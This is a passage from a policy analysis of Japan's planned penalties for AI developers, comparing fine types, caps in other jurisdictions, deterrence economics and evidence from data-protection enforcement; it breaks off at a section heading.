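If the company repairs the assistant on the last day, four months after discovering the problem, it pays no fine. If it misses the deadline, it faces the planned maximum of 100 million yen. The hospital might sue for its losses under other laws, but the AI Promotion Act would not make the company compensate it.

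With a direct penalty, the company would have risked a fine from April onward. It would have had a financial reason to repair the assistant before anyone attacked the hospital, and the government could have fined the company in June without first issuing an order.

The government would also have had more to prove. No developer can make a model refuse every harmful request, so criminals succeeding once does not show that the safeguards were inadequate. Officials would have had to show what a reasonable company would have done in April. The company's records would have made that easy in this case, but in many others the developer would not have known about the weakness until someone used it.

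The June demand for records would also become more difficult, because the records would now be evidence for punishing the company, and it would have a strong reason to delay or to reveal as little as possible. Under an indirect penalty, the company can tell officials what went wrong without risking a fine under the AI Promotion Act for the original failure.

### Whether the choice is right

The best argument for indirect penalties is that the safety duty is still vague. The government has not said how reliably a model must refuse dangerous requests, and the answer will change as people find new ways around the safeguards. A company that makes an honest mistake should have a chance to correct it.

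That argument is weaker for the few companies that Japan plans to cover, most of which will have lawyers and safety researchers. These companies are better placed than officials to know where their models are dangerous. The company in the example knew that the assistant had a problem without receiving an order.

The drawback of indirect penalties is that such a company can wait for the order without paying anything. The state has to discover the failure, examine it and ask for a correction before it can threaten a fine, and a higher maximum does not shorten any of those steps. The delay may be tolerable when the company can stop the harm in time, but a model that gives someone usable instructions for a biological weapon may cause harm before the state issues its first recommendation.

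Even obeying an order may not solve the problem for long. If the order covers only the "training exercise" trick, the company can comply and then wait for a new recommendation when criminals find another. To reduce this risk, officials could order the company to maintain a working system for finding and fixing such weaknesses. But a broader order would be harder to enforce because it would bring back some of the vagueness that orders are supposed to remove.

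Japan can use different kinds of penalties for different duties. A direct penalty makes sense for failing to report a serious incident, provided the law defines "serious" clearly. A company can tell whether it has sent a report much more easily than it can tell whether its safeguards are good enough, and officials can't issue a useful order about an incident they know nothing about. South Korea makes a similar distinction by allowing immediate fines for failing to notify users or appoint a domestic agent.

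Indirect penalties are reasonable for the safety duty while the standards are new, if the government can also issue emergency orders. In the example, officials could then have ordered the repair in June, as soon as they had the records, instead of in August. They still could not have fined the company for leaving the weakness open in April.

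## Choosing the kind of fine and its ceiling

The reported maximum penalties are 100 million yen for a company that disobeys an order and a year in prison for an individual. Both figures come only from Faisal's article, which gives no source for them. The article cites the Japan Times only for the claim that the drafters apparently had ChatGPT and Claude in mind.

The figures are still plausible, because they match the penalties for defying an order in two existing Japanese laws, one on personal data and one on online platforms. But the match does not confirm them, since a reporter who knew those laws could have reached the same numbers by assuming that the government would copy their penalties.

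### Kinds of fine in Japanese law

If Faisal is right about the year in prison, the 100 million yen is almost certainly a criminal fine (*bakkin*), because only a criminal court can send someone to prison.

The office that issues an order cannot impose a criminal fine for defying that order. It has to refer the case to the police or to prosecutors, who may decline to bring charges even when they have enough evidence. If they charge the company, they have to prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt. Japanese courts can impose fines of up to 1 million yen (about $6,280) in a written procedure without a trial, if the accused agrees. Larger fines, including any that would matter to a large AI company, require a full trial.

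To prove the offence of disobeying an order, prosecutors would have to show that officials issued a valid order, that the company received it, and that someone responsible knowingly failed to carry it out by the deadline. They would not have to show that the AI system had harmed anyone. Disobedience is easy to prove if the order told the company to block a particular kind of request by 31 August, but much harder if it told the company to maintain an adequate system for finding weaknesses. Officials who want a prosecution to succeed therefore have a reason to write narrow orders.

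An administrative fine (*karyo*) is not a criminal punishment and leaves no criminal record. Under national laws, a district court imposes it in a simpler procedure, without a prosecution. These fines are small and usually punish failures such as late registration. The Companies Act, for example, caps them at 1 million yen. An administrative fine of 100 million yen would be far larger than is normal in Japanese law.

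In South Korea, by contrast, a court decides an administrative fine only if the company objects, so officials need much less time and evidence to impose one.

The remaining option is a surcharge (*kachokin*), set by a formula in the statute. The Japan Fair Trade Commission, the competition regulator, charges members of a cartel 10% of their sales of the product concerned. It must prove that the cartel existed, but not that anyone meant to break the law. If the conditions are met, the commission generally has to impose the amount the formula produces, and the company can challenge the decision in court.

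A company may have to pay both a surcharge and a criminal fine for the same conduct. Japan's Supreme Court accepted this in a 1998 ruling on companies that had rigged bids for government contracts. Choosing a criminal fine for the AI law would therefore not rule out adding a surcharge.

### Fining a company for what its employee did

Japan's Penal Code is written for individuals. Courts can convict a company only if another statute contains a dual-liability clause (*ryobatsu kitei*), which makes the company liable to a fine when one of its managers or employees commits an offence in the course of its business.

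If the head of product at an AI company receives a corrective order and decides to ignore it, the company is also liable once prosecutors prove that this person committed the offence, even if they do not charge the person. The company can avoid liability by showing that it took proper care in choosing and supervising its staff, a defence the Supreme Court extended to corporations in 1965. This defence can help a company whose employee broke the rules without its knowledge, but it is unlikely to help if management read the order and chose to disobey it.

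For decades the maximum fine for a company was normally the same as for its employee, so a large corporation could be fined no more than a sum that would hurt one person. In 1992 the Diet separated the two maximums in the Antimonopoly Act, Japan's main competition law. It raised the maximum for companies in cartels from 5 million yen to 100 million, and then to 500 million in 2002. Many Japanese laws now set the company's maximum at a hundred times the individual's.

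If the AI amendment follows this pattern, the court will probably be able to fine the individual up to 1 million yen instead of imprisoning them. Faisal's article does not mention such a fine.

### Whether 100 million yen is the usual figure

The closest precedent is the Act on the Protection of Personal Information. Its regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, normally recommends a correction first, issues an order if the company does nothing, and can seek a penalty only if the company disobeys the order. The AI plan has the same steps. The Act's Articles 178 and 184 set the penalty for defying an order at up to a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 million yen for an individual, and a fine of up to 100 million yen for a company.

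The maximum fine for a company was 300,000 yen until December 2020, when an amendment multiplied it by more than 300. Lawmakers wanted the fine to reflect how much more money a company has than a person.

The privacy law also lets the commission skip the recommendation and issue an emergency order if it must act quickly to protect people's rights. Defying an emergency order carries the same penalty. The drafters of the AI bill could follow this Japanese model for the emergency orders that some working group members asked for, and would not need a separate fine for them.

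The second precedent is the Information Distribution Platform Act, in force since April 2025. It requires very large online platforms to promptly handle requests to remove harmful posts and to publish their removal rules. The communications ministry enforces it, also moving from a recommendation to an order and then to a penalty. The maximum penalties are the same as in the privacy law.

Other Japanese laws have different figures for defying an order.

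| Law | Maximum for an individual | Maximum for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the Protection of Personal Information | 1 year in prison or 1 million yen | 100 million yen |
| Information Distribution Platform Act | 1 year in prison or 1 million yen | 100 million yen |
| Antimonopoly Act | 2 years in prison or 3 million yen | 300 million yen |
| Law on misleading advertising and excessive prizes | 2 years in prison or 3 million yen | 300 million yen |
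| 2020 law on the transparency of digital platforms | 1 million yen | 1 million yen |
| Planned AI amendment, as reported by Faisal | 1 year in prison | 100 million yen |

A maximum fine of 100 million yen is common in recent laws on data and online services, but it is not a fixed standard. The 2020 transparency law applies to some of the largest companies in the world, including those that run app stores and online marketplaces, yet its maximum is 1 million yen. The laws on competition and advertising allow fines of up to 300 million yen.

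The government can fairly defend 100 million yen as consistent with its treatment of similar companies, but consistency would support a higher figure just as well. It is hard to see why a company should risk a larger fine for defying an order to stop a misleading advertisement than for defying an order to stop its AI from helping people make biological weapons. The fine for the advertisement can reach 300 million yen (about $1.9 million), three times the reported maximum for the AI.

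The privacy law is the better model for procedure. It is a weaker guide to the amount, because the harms that led Japan to review the AI law are more serious than most of those that lead to privacy orders. A maximum of 300 million yen would still be familiar in Japanese law, and the drafters could adopt it without creating a new kind of penalty.

Copying the privacy law would also bring in its slow process for punishing violations. In January 2023 the Personal Information Protection Commission filed a criminal complaint against the operator of a website that published the details of people who had gone bankrupt, after the operator ignored an order to stop. The commission could do nothing more to punish the operator for ignoring the order, because prosecutors decide whether to bring charges.

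### The separate fine for withholding information

Faisal's 100 million yen is the maximum fine for disobeying an order. None of the reports gives an amount for refusing a demand for information or filing a false report. Japanese laws often set a separate, much lower maximum for these offences.

Under the privacy law, a company or individual that refuses to report to the regulator or lies to it faces a criminal fine of up to 500,000 yen, or about $3,140. If Japan's AI law copied this provision too, its maximum fine for refusing to answer officials would be about a seventh of South Korea's cap, even though its maximum for disobeying an order would be thirty times the cap.

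That would be odd, since the one documented failure of the AI Promotion Act is that businesses did not cooperate with an inquiry. A company could pay 500,000 yen and withhold its records, and officials might then lack the evidence they needed to issue an order.

Here too the drafters could follow the Antimonopoly Act. Since an amendment in 2019, a company that obstructs the competition regulator's inspection has faced a fine of up to 200 million yen, because investigators cannot prove a cartel without documents. AI regulators would also depend on companies for evidence. The developer has the test results, the records of misuse and the computers that run the model, and outsiders who use the product can learn only part of what these would show.

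One argument for a lower figure is that a company might miss something in an honest attempt to answer a broad demand for information. SB Intuitions, one of the Japanese companies at the November hearing, asked the government to demand only what it needed and to avoid an excessive burden over trade secrets, 日本時事新聞 reports. However, a criminal fine normally requires intent, so an honest omission should not lead to one. The bill could also limit the larger fine to outright refusals and deliberate falsehoods.

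### Japanese penalties based on sales or gains

Japan already has a penalty for large technology companies that is based on their sales. The smartphone competition law, fully in force since 18 December 2025, bars Apple and Google from using their control of phone software to shut out rivals. A company that breaks certain prohibitions in the law must pay the Japan Fair Trade Commission 20% of its Japanese sales of the goods or services concerned, or 30% if it has done so before. The law sets no maximum in yen.

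This surcharge is a direct penalty, the approach the working group rejected for AI. To combine a sales-based surcharge with indirect penalties, Japan would have to adapt the formula, for example by counting only sales made after an order's deadline.

A newer precedent bases the penalty on profits rather than sales. On 10 July 2026 the upper house passed an amendment to the privacy law that requires companies to pay a penalty equal to the profits they made from illegally obtaining or using personal data. The penalty will apply only to serious cases affecting more than 1,000 people, according to a Jiji report carried by Tuoi Tre News, *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026). The amendment is due to take effect within two years of promulgation.

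The limit of 1,000 people was a concession to business groups, which feared that a broader penalty would discourage legitimate uses of data. Opposition parties criticised the system as insufficient. The same amendment lets companies collect and share personal data, including medical histories and criminal records, without consent for statistical analysis and AI development. The Diet relaxed the rules for most companies and added a narrow penalty for abuse, and the government presents its plan for the AI law in the same way.

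The amendment shows that a majority in the Diet will accept a surcharge in a law meant to help the AI industry, and how far business concerns can narrow that surcharge. A threshold based on the number of people affected would work badly for AI safety. A company that trades in stolen data affects more people as its database grows, but a model may endanger a city by giving a single user usable instructions for an attack, even if it has done nothing to its other users.

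### The maximum fines in foreign AI laws

The working group wants Japan's rules to fit with those of other countries, but the countries it might copy have chosen very different fines.

*Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, by the data policy think tank FPF, puts the maximum fines in the European Union's AI Act between 7.5 million and 35 million euros, or between 1% and 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The highest maximum is for uses of AI that the Act bans. Article 101 sets a lower maximum, 3% or 15 million euros, which is the relevant one for Japan because it applies to companies that supply general-purpose models. For any company with a turnover above 500 million euros, 3% is more than 15 million euros.

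California's law on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, sets a fixed cap of $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027, has the same cap for a first violation and a $3 million cap for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have allowed fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, but the governor negotiated lower caps before signing the bill.

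| Law | Maximum | What leads to a fine | Who imposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher | Breaking a duty, withholding information or access to a model, or failing to take a required measure, intentionally or through negligence | The European Commission |
| California's frontier AI law | $1 million per violation | Failing to publish required documents or report an incident, making false statements, or breaking the company's own safety framework | A court, after the state attorney general sues |
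| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Failing to file required reports or making false statements | A court, after the state attorney general sues |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 30 million won (about $21,000) | Breaking certain duties or disobeying an order | The Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Japan's planned amendment, as reported | 100 million yen (about $628,000) | Disobeying an order | Probably a criminal court, after prosecution |

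The column on what leads to a fine matters as much as the amounts. A company in California can be fined $1 million for failing to report an incident, even if no official has asked it for anything.

The EU also sets the same maximum fine for withholding information as for breaking a safety duty. Japan could follow this approach without basing its fines on a percentage of turnover, by setting the same fine for refusing to report as for defying an order.

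Japan would need a maximum fine of about 160 million yen to match the American one. That is close to the reported figure, so Japan has little reason to abandon its usual amounts for the sake of international consistency, unless it prefers the European approach. New York's higher cap for repeated violations is a more useful model, because a company that has already defied one order was not deterred by the standard fine.

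Japanese courts can already punish repeated defiance to some extent. When they sentence a defendant for several offences at once, the maximum fine is the sum of the maximums for each offence. A company that disobeyed three separate orders could therefore be fined up to 300 million yen, but only if officials issued several orders and the courts treated each refusal as a separate offence. Setting a higher maximum for a second refusal would be a more certain way to punish repeated defiance.

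### What the same refusal would cost under each approach

The example of the company with the unsafe coding assistant shows how much the methods differ. Suppose the assistant is the company's only product and earns 2 billion yen a month in Japan and 20 billion yen a month worldwide. Fixing it would cost 50 million yen, but the company ignores the corrective order for three months.

| Method | Calculation | Amount |
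|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | The reported Japanese maximum | Up to 100 million yen |
| Cap based on Japanese turnover | 3% of 24 billion yen a year | Up to 720 million yen |
| Cap based on worldwide turnover | 3% of 240 billion yen a year | Up to 7.2 billion yen |
| Sales-based surcharge, at the rate in the smartphone law | 20% of 6 billion yen in Japanese sales during the refusal | 1.2 billion yen |
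| Gain-based surcharge, counting only the saved repair | The cost of the repair | 50 million yen |

A court could impose less than the maximum under any of the caps. The surcharges would not normally leave the regulator that choice.

The last figure depends heavily on how the law defines a gain. If the company could have fixed the assistant without interrupting the service, it gained only the 50 million yen it saved. If the fix would have required withdrawing the assistant for three months, the gain also includes the profit on 6 billion yen of sales. The company and the regulator would each have good reason to disagree about which case applies.

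### The case for and against a fixed cap

A fixed cap is the easiest to put into the bill. The drafters can take the wording from the existing laws on personal data and online platforms, and prosecutors do not have to examine the company's accounts. Working group members asked for predictable rules, and a fixed cap lets companies plan for a known maximum when deciding whether to offer a service in Japan.

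A fine that doesn't depend on sales also suits the offence. Two companies that ignore the same order have shown the same disregard for the state, whatever their size. A small company whose model can help with a cyberattack may be as dangerous as a large one.

FPF's analysis of the AI Promotion Act, written before the government planned any fines, offers another argument for a modest amount. It noted reports that officials would probably be able to name companies in serious cases, and argued that the damage to a company's reputation could be a powerful deterrent in Japan. If that is right, the fine does not need to be large enough to deter companies on its own. But the possibility of being named did not stop some businesses from refusing to cooperate with the state's inquiry. The working group has not named them, so their refusal does not show what effect actual naming would have.

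The weakness of a fixed cap is that it has to suit companies of every size. This matters less in Japan than in South Korea because the Japanese penalties would cover fewer companies, but a Japanese developer that just passes the threshold would still face the same maximum as Google.

Fixed caps also go out of date. The Diet raised the company maximum in the Antimonopoly Act a hundredfold between 1992 and 2002, and raised the one in the privacy law even more sharply in 2020. AI companies can grow much faster than parliaments amend laws, so the bill should at least require the government to review the cap every few years.

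### The case for and against a share of turnover

A turnover-based cap rises as a company grows, without a new law. It also addresses the concern about small developers, because a firm with low sales has a low maximum fine. The EU's cap cannot fall below 15 million euros, so a company with a dangerous model and few sales can still face a serious fine.

The drafters would have to choose which turnover to count. Worldwide turnover is harder to shrink by booking sales elsewhere, but it includes businesses that have nothing to do with AI. Google's advertising business would give it a far higher maximum fine than a specialist developer with an equally popular model. Counting only Japanese AI sales would be fairer in that respect, but many people use chatbots for free, and a company may sell AI as part of a larger package with no separate price.

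The more serious difficulty in Japan is legal, because criminal fines there are normally stated in yen and the percentage-based penalties are surcharges. A surcharge would need an agency with the power and staff to determine a company's sales, as the Japan Fair Trade Commission has. The AI Safety Institute evaluates models and has no comparable experience with company accounts. The government could build that capacity, but doing so would be a large addition to a bill it wants to submit in the 2027 session.

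Opponents can also point to the purpose of the AI Promotion Act, which FPF describes as a response to low investment. FPF cites a 2024 Stanford University index that placed Japan twelfth in the world for private investment in AI. A developer might postpone a Japanese launch if one dispute with officials could cost it a share of its worldwide sales. This objection is much stronger against a direct penalty for inadequate safeguards than against a penalty for defying an order. A company can avoid a penalty for defiance by obeying the order or, if it believes the order is unlawful, by asking a court to suspend it.

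### The case for and against taking away the gain

A gain-based surcharge is fair in that a company should not keep money it made by defying the state. It also has the most recent support in the Diet. Companies that gained little would pay little, which makes the surcharge easier to defend to business groups than a percentage of all sales.

A fine based on the company's gain suits the misuse of data better than it suits AI safety. A company that sells personal data illegally has prices and customers, so a regulator can work out what it earned. A company that leaves a safeguard weak gains mostly by avoiding costs or delays, and the best evidence of either is in its internal estimates. A company that refuses to hand over records may have no measurable gain from refusing, beyond whatever the records would have revealed.

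The gain can also be tiny compared with the harm. In the example, the company saved 50 million yen, while the attack on a single hospital could kill patients. A penalty equal to the gain would leave the company no worse off than if it had obeyed, so it can be added to a criminal fine but is a poor replacement for one.

Japan could take gains into account without a surcharge. The Corporation Tax Act sets a maximum criminal fine of 10 million yen for tax evasion, but lets the court exceed it, up to the amount of tax evaded. The AI bill could do the same, with an ordinary maximum of 100 or 300 million yen and a higher one where prosecutors can prove that the company gained more than that by disobeying. Prosecutors would have to calculate the gain only when it was worth the effort, and the drafters would not have to create a new surcharge system.

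## Working out whether a fine of a given size deters

A fine of 100 million yen can match the fines in other Japanese laws and still be too small to change what an AI company does. Under the standard economic test, a company that cares only about money will obey a rule if the penalty it expects for breaking it is larger than the gain. The test goes back to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham in 1789, and Gary Becker revived it in *Crime and Punishment* (1968).

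### The basic test

A fine deters if p × F is greater than G.

- F is the fine the company would actually pay, which may be well below the legal maximum.
- p is the probability that the company has to pay. Officials must discover the breach, bring a case and win it, so p is lower than the chance of discovery alone.
- G is what the company gains by not complying, including the costs it avoids and the profits it keeps.

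The expected penalty is p × F. A company with a one in ten chance of paying 100 million yen faces an expected penalty of 10 million yen. For the expected penalty to exceed G, the fine has to exceed G ÷ p, so it must grow as the chance of paying it shrinks.

Polinsky and Shavell's survey of the economics of enforcement, *Law, Public Enforcement of* (2008), points out that people respond to the probability of being punished as they perceive it, which may be wrong. Nobody yet knows how often Japan would punish an AI company, so the first few cases would strongly affect what companies expect.

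According to the survey, a government that wants companies to take account of the harm they cause should also consider h ÷ p as the size of the fine, where h is the harm. A company facing that fine would break the rule only if it gained more than everyone else lost. This makes sense for some kinds of pollution, which may be worth tolerating if the product is valuable enough, but less sense for a corrective order, because the government has already decided that the company should obey.

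For the worst harms, the formula also produces fines that few companies could pay. If a cyberattack caused 1 trillion yen of damage and the company had a one in ten chance of having to pay, the fine would have to be 10 trillion yen (about $63 billion). Polinsky and Shavell suggest punishing the dangerous act rather than the harm it causes. A fine for storing chemicals in a substandard tank can be smaller than a fine for a spill, because not every substandard tank leaks.

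### Defying an order

The amounts in the next two examples are hypothetical. They use the company from earlier sections, whose coding assistant helps criminals write attack software.

Officials can easily see that a company has missed the deadline in an order, so p may be close to 1. Suppose it is 0.9 and the repair costs 50 million yen. At the reported Japanese maximum, the expected penalty is 90 million yen, so the company saves money by obeying, as it would even if the fine were only 56 million yen.

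However, officials may know that the company defied the order and still fail to get it fined, because a criminal fine requires a prosecution. If the chance of a conviction fell below 50%, defying the order would be cheaper than the repair. Delay also weakens the fine. For a company that can earn 10% a year on its money, paying 100 million yen after five years of appeals is like paying about 62 million yen today.

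The result changes if obeying the order is expensive. Suppose the order requires the company to suspend the assistant for a month, and the assistant makes a profit of 1 billion yen a month in Japan. If the company ignored the order, it would earn back the expected penalty in less than three days.

Officials could issue further orders and seek a new fine each time. The table compares one fine with three, assuming each fine has a 90% chance of being paid in full.

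| What the order requires | Gain from defying it | Expected penalty, one fine | Expected penalty, three fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A repair costing 50 million yen | 50 million yen | 90 million yen: the company obeys | 270 million yen: the company obeys |
| A repair costing 200 million yen | 200 million yen | 90 million yen: the company defies it | 270 million yen: the company obeys |
| A month's suspension | 1 billion yen | 90 million yen: the company defies it | 270 million yen: the company defies it |

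Repeated fines work well when a company gains only a one-off saving by disobeying, such as the cost of a repair. A company that defies a suspension order keeps earning profits, so the fines have to accumulate faster than the profits do. In this example, officials would need to issue a new order, and win a conviction for defying it, for every two to three days that the service stayed online. A daily penalty written into the law would be more practical. With a 90% chance of payment, a penalty of 40 million yen a day would cost the company an expected 36 million, which is more than the assistant's daily profit of about 33 million.

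The probability of paying also affects the comparison with South Korea, whose cap of 30 million won is worth about 3.3 million yen. Suppose Korean officials, who don't need a prosecution, collected fines in nine cases out of ten, while Japanese prosecutors succeeded in only one out of ten. A Japanese fine of 100 million yen would be about thirty times the Korean cap, but the expected penalty would be only about three times as large, at 10 million yen compared with 3 million. For now, the Korean grace period makes the expected penalty for most breaches there zero.

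### Hiding an incident

A company is much more likely to avoid punishment if it hides an incident. Suppose a company learns before anyone else that criminals have used its assistant to attack a hospital. Reporting this would cost it 300 million yen in repairs and lost customers. If it stays silent, there is a 5% chance that officials will find out and get it fined.

To deter the company, the fine would have to exceed 6 billion yen, twenty times what the company saves by staying silent. With a maximum fine of 100 million yen, the expected penalty would be only 5 million yen. If Japan copied its privacy law's 500,000 yen fine for withholding information, the expected penalty would be 25,000 yen, or about $157.

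Better detection would reduce the fine needed. If inspections raised the probability of detection from 5% to 50%, a fine a little above 600 million yen would be enough. Inspections alone could not make a maximum fine of 100 million yen sufficient in this example, because even if detection were certain, the fine would be less than the 300 million yen saved.

A cap of 3% of worldwide turnover, or 7.2 billion yen for this company, could be high enough to deter it without better detection. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected penalty would be 360 million yen, slightly more than the cost of reporting. The cap would deter the company only if it expected a fine close to the maximum.

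New orders don't help here, because officials don't know about the incident. A separate fine for each hidden incident wouldn't change the calculation much either, because a company that hid five incidents would face five times the expected penalty but would also have saved five times as much.

### The caps as a share of revenue

OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune. The next table shows how long a developer of that size would take to bring in enough revenue to cover the maximum fine, compared with a hypothetical Japanese developer that earns 500 million yen (about $3.1 million) a year.

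| Maximum fine | Developer with $50 billion a year | Developer with 500 million yen a year |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea: 30 million won (about $21,000) | 13 seconds | About two and a half days |
| Japan, as reported: 100 million yen (about $628,000) | Under 7 minutes | 73 days |
| 3% of worldwide turnover | 11 days ($1.5 billion) | 11 days (15 million yen) |

The last row leaves out the European Union's alternative maximum of 15 million euros, which is more than five years of the small developer's revenue.

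The table shows how heavy each fine would be, but not whether it would deter. That depends on what the company gains by disobeying, and the basic test does not include revenue. A company with $50 billion in revenue saves money by spending 50 million yen on a repair to avoid an expected penalty of 90 million yen. The small developer might defy the same order, even at the risk of losing a fifth of its annual revenue, if obeying meant withdrawing its only product.

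*Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) argues that a fine of one million euros would not deter a firm with billions in profit. This is true if the firm gains more than a million euros from the breach, which is likely when the breach is part of its main business and less likely when an order requires a cheap technical fix.

A company's size matters indirectly, because a suspension order costs a popular service more. Senior managers may also ignore a fine worth seven minutes of revenue and let a product team whose bonus depends on keeping the service running decide whether to comply.

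### When a small fine makes things worse

The basic test counts only the cost of a fine, but a fine can also show people how seriously the authorities take a breach.

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. Parents often collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late, while the other four continued without one.

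At the six centres, late arrivals rose from an average of 8 per centre each week to about 16 while the fine was in force. After the centres dropped the fine, the average was about 19. At the four other centres, the average fell from 10 to 8 over the same period.

Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation is that parents had not known how a centre would react if they were late too often. It might, for example, have excluded their child. Once the centres introduced the fine, parents had reason to think 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. Removing the fine did not restore the earlier uncertainty.

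This is a real danger for a law with a very low cap. An AI company that ignores Japanese officials today does not know what they will do next. If the law set a fine of 500,000 yen for refusing to hand over records, the company might see the fine as the price of keeping them secret.

But nobody had ordered the parents to come on time, and their lateness was a mild problem that the centres had tolerated. A company fined for defying an order still has to obey it. Gneezy and Rustichini also accept that a very large fine might have stopped parents from coming late. A French city that fined late parents had the opposite result from Haifa. Its fine rose with the parents' income and the length of the delay, and the city could eventually exclude the child.

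The study is therefore a good argument against a token fine. It doesn't show that a fine of 100 million yen would backfire, and it provides little evidence about the amount between the two at which people stop treating a fine as a price.

### Penalties compared with inspections

Research on corporate crime is more directly relevant, but its results are weak. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 265 studies of laws, punishments, inspections and other official measures against corporate offending. It found no consistent evidence that punishment alone deterred companies. Of the 25 average effects it calculated for all the measures, 16 pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant.

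Combinations of measures did better. In six sets of results for companies, the average correlation between using several measures and less offending was 0.11, which is small but statistically significant.

Two years later, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016), in *What Works?*, analysed 80 results from 58 studies. Regulatory policy, which includes inspections, was the only single approach with a significant effect on companies, and its effect was inconsistent. Combinations of approaches again had a consistent effect. The researchers recommended regular inspections, cooperation with the industry and education for it. *In Search of Donald Campbell*, a commentary on their work, also identified more frequent inspections as particularly important.

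Both reviews compared types of measures, not small fines with large ones, so they do not show that the size of a fine is irrelevant. Simpson and colleagues noted that corporate offenders generally faced a low risk of detection and were often fined less than the harm they had caused. Under the basic test, such punishment would not be expected to deter much.

The underlying research also has problems. In the 2014 review, studies with weaker designs tended to find stronger deterrence. About 78% of the results came from the United States, and nearly half concerned environmental offences. An inspector can measure the waste a factory releases into a river, but an inspector visiting an AI company would need to know which requests to test, and the company could change the model the next day.

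Becker argued that a government could save money by raising fines and catching fewer offenders, because the expected penalty would stay the same. That is attractive when there are thousands of factories to inspect. But if Japan's law covers perhaps ten AI companies, officials could examine every one of them each year, an advantage that most regulators in these studies lacked. The main difficulty would be finding enough people with the technical skill to do it.

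### Evidence from data protection fines

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, provides evidence about some of the same large technology companies. Before it took effect in May 2018, some European countries capped fines at a couple of thousand euros, which *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) describes as inconsequential to many businesses. The GDPR raised the maximum to 4% of worldwide turnover or 20 million euros, whichever is higher.

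A high maximum fine does not seem to be enough to make websites comply quickly. Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, used archived pages from 11,364 websites in 30 countries to check whether banners asking for permission to track visitors had a "reject all" button. The share that did rose from 2.94% in 2018 to 30.66% in 2024. The GDPR's maximum fine did not change in those six years, but regulators published clearer guidance and took more action, and compliance was higher in countries where they did so.

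This suggests that enforcement mattered more than the maximum fine, although the study cannot separate the effect of fines from that of guidance. The researchers' software also missed many banners, and Toubiana works for CNIL, the French regulator whose work the study covers. In 2024, more than two thirds of the banners still had no such button.

Google's case is more encouraging for supporters of moderate fines. In December 2021 CNIL fined Google and Meta for making it harder to refuse tracking than to accept it, and Google then changed its banners throughout the EU. GRC Report's *The Impact of CNIL's Action Plan on Cookies (2020-2022)* puts Google's cookie fines over the whole period at 250 million euros, only about 0.1% of its parent company's 2021 revenue.

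A company can therefore change what it does after a fine that is small compared with its revenue. But Google was also responding to CNIL's order to change the banner within three months or pay a further 100,000 euros for each day of delay. And adding a button was much cheaper than withdrawing a product would have been.

CNIL, France's data protection regulator, issued 94 orders and only 8 sanctions over cookies between 2020 and 2022. It had first published its rules and given websites time to adapt, much as South Korea is doing with AI. CNIL concluded in *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies* (2023) that its plan had a substantial impact, though it was assessing its own work.

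*ConsentDiff at Scale* (Guo, 2025) followed 2,400 websites for nine months to try to isolate the effect of enforcement. After regulators announced enforcement action, the share of sites with a visible "reject all" button rose by 9.3 percentage points. Affected and unaffected sites had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes it more likely that the announcements caused the change. However, the paper does not name the announcements or compare large fines with small ones.

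*Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026) found that 525 popular websites, each visited from ten countries, made about half as many connections to tracking companies when the visit came from the EU. Germany and Spain, the two EU countries in the study, had the most active enforcement. They also require websites to ask users before tracking them, so the difference cannot be attributed to fines alone.

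Data protection law also shows that the expected penalty can be low even when the cap is high. *Data Protection Day* (2025), an analysis by the privacy campaign group noyb, found that only 1.3% of cases before EU regulators between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. If a company assumed it had the same chance of being fined, the fine would have to be about 77 times its gain from breaking the law to deter it. However, regulators watch the largest companies more closely, and many complaints do not involve a breach.

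Fines may also go unpaid after regulators impose them. European regulators had imposed 7.1 billion euros in GDPR fines by January 2026, more than half of it in Ireland, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). Yet companies had paid only about 20 million of the more than 4 billion euros in Irish fines, according to Privacy Laws & Business's *Are data protection fines effective?* Some of the rest was still under appeal. Companies may eventually have to pay, but they can use the money until then.

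The European experience is most relevant to corrective orders that require a visible and fairly cheap change. Anyone can check whether a website has a button, but it is much harder to check whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon, or whether a company has reported everything it knows.

### Consequences besides the fine

A company that defies the government may lose more than the fine. The basic test can include these other losses by adding them to the expected penalty.

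Prison differs from a fine because a company cannot serve the sentence for its manager. Polinsky and Shavell explain that the threat of prison can be useful even when a company is rich enough to pay any fine. The company can dismiss the manager or withhold a bonus, but these punishments may be small compared with the harm the manager could cause. The year in prison reported by Faisal might therefore worry an executive more than the 100 million yen fine, if the executive believed a Japanese court could impose the prison sentence.

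Public naming deters firms through the reactions of customers and investors. A firm's share price often falls when a regulator announces a fine, and the loss in market value can exceed the fine. Simpson and colleagues suggested that some of the deterrence attributed to prosecution might come from damage to a company's reputation. But some firms have little reputation to lose, and a developer that gives its model away has fewer paying customers who might leave.

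Lost contracts could matter especially to companies that sell to governments and banks. Japanese public bodies already suspend companies from bidding for contracts after certain offences, such as rigging bids. No similar rule appears in the accounts of the AI bill. Suppose a company expects 400 million yen in profit from public contracts and believes that defying an order would carry a 25% chance of losing them. That adds 100 million yen to its expected penalty, which equals the whole reported fine.

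In noyb's survey of data protection professionals, 67.4% said that a fine against their own company would push decision-makers towards compliance, and 61.5% said the same of fines against other companies. The second figure suggests that fining one AI company could influence the rest. These are opinions, however, and noyb campaigns for tougher enforcement.

These other consequences strengthen the case for a moderate fine when a company has a valuable reputation and many Japanese customers. They do less to deter companies that hide incidents, because a company that isn't caught avoids them as well as the fine.

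### The case against high fines

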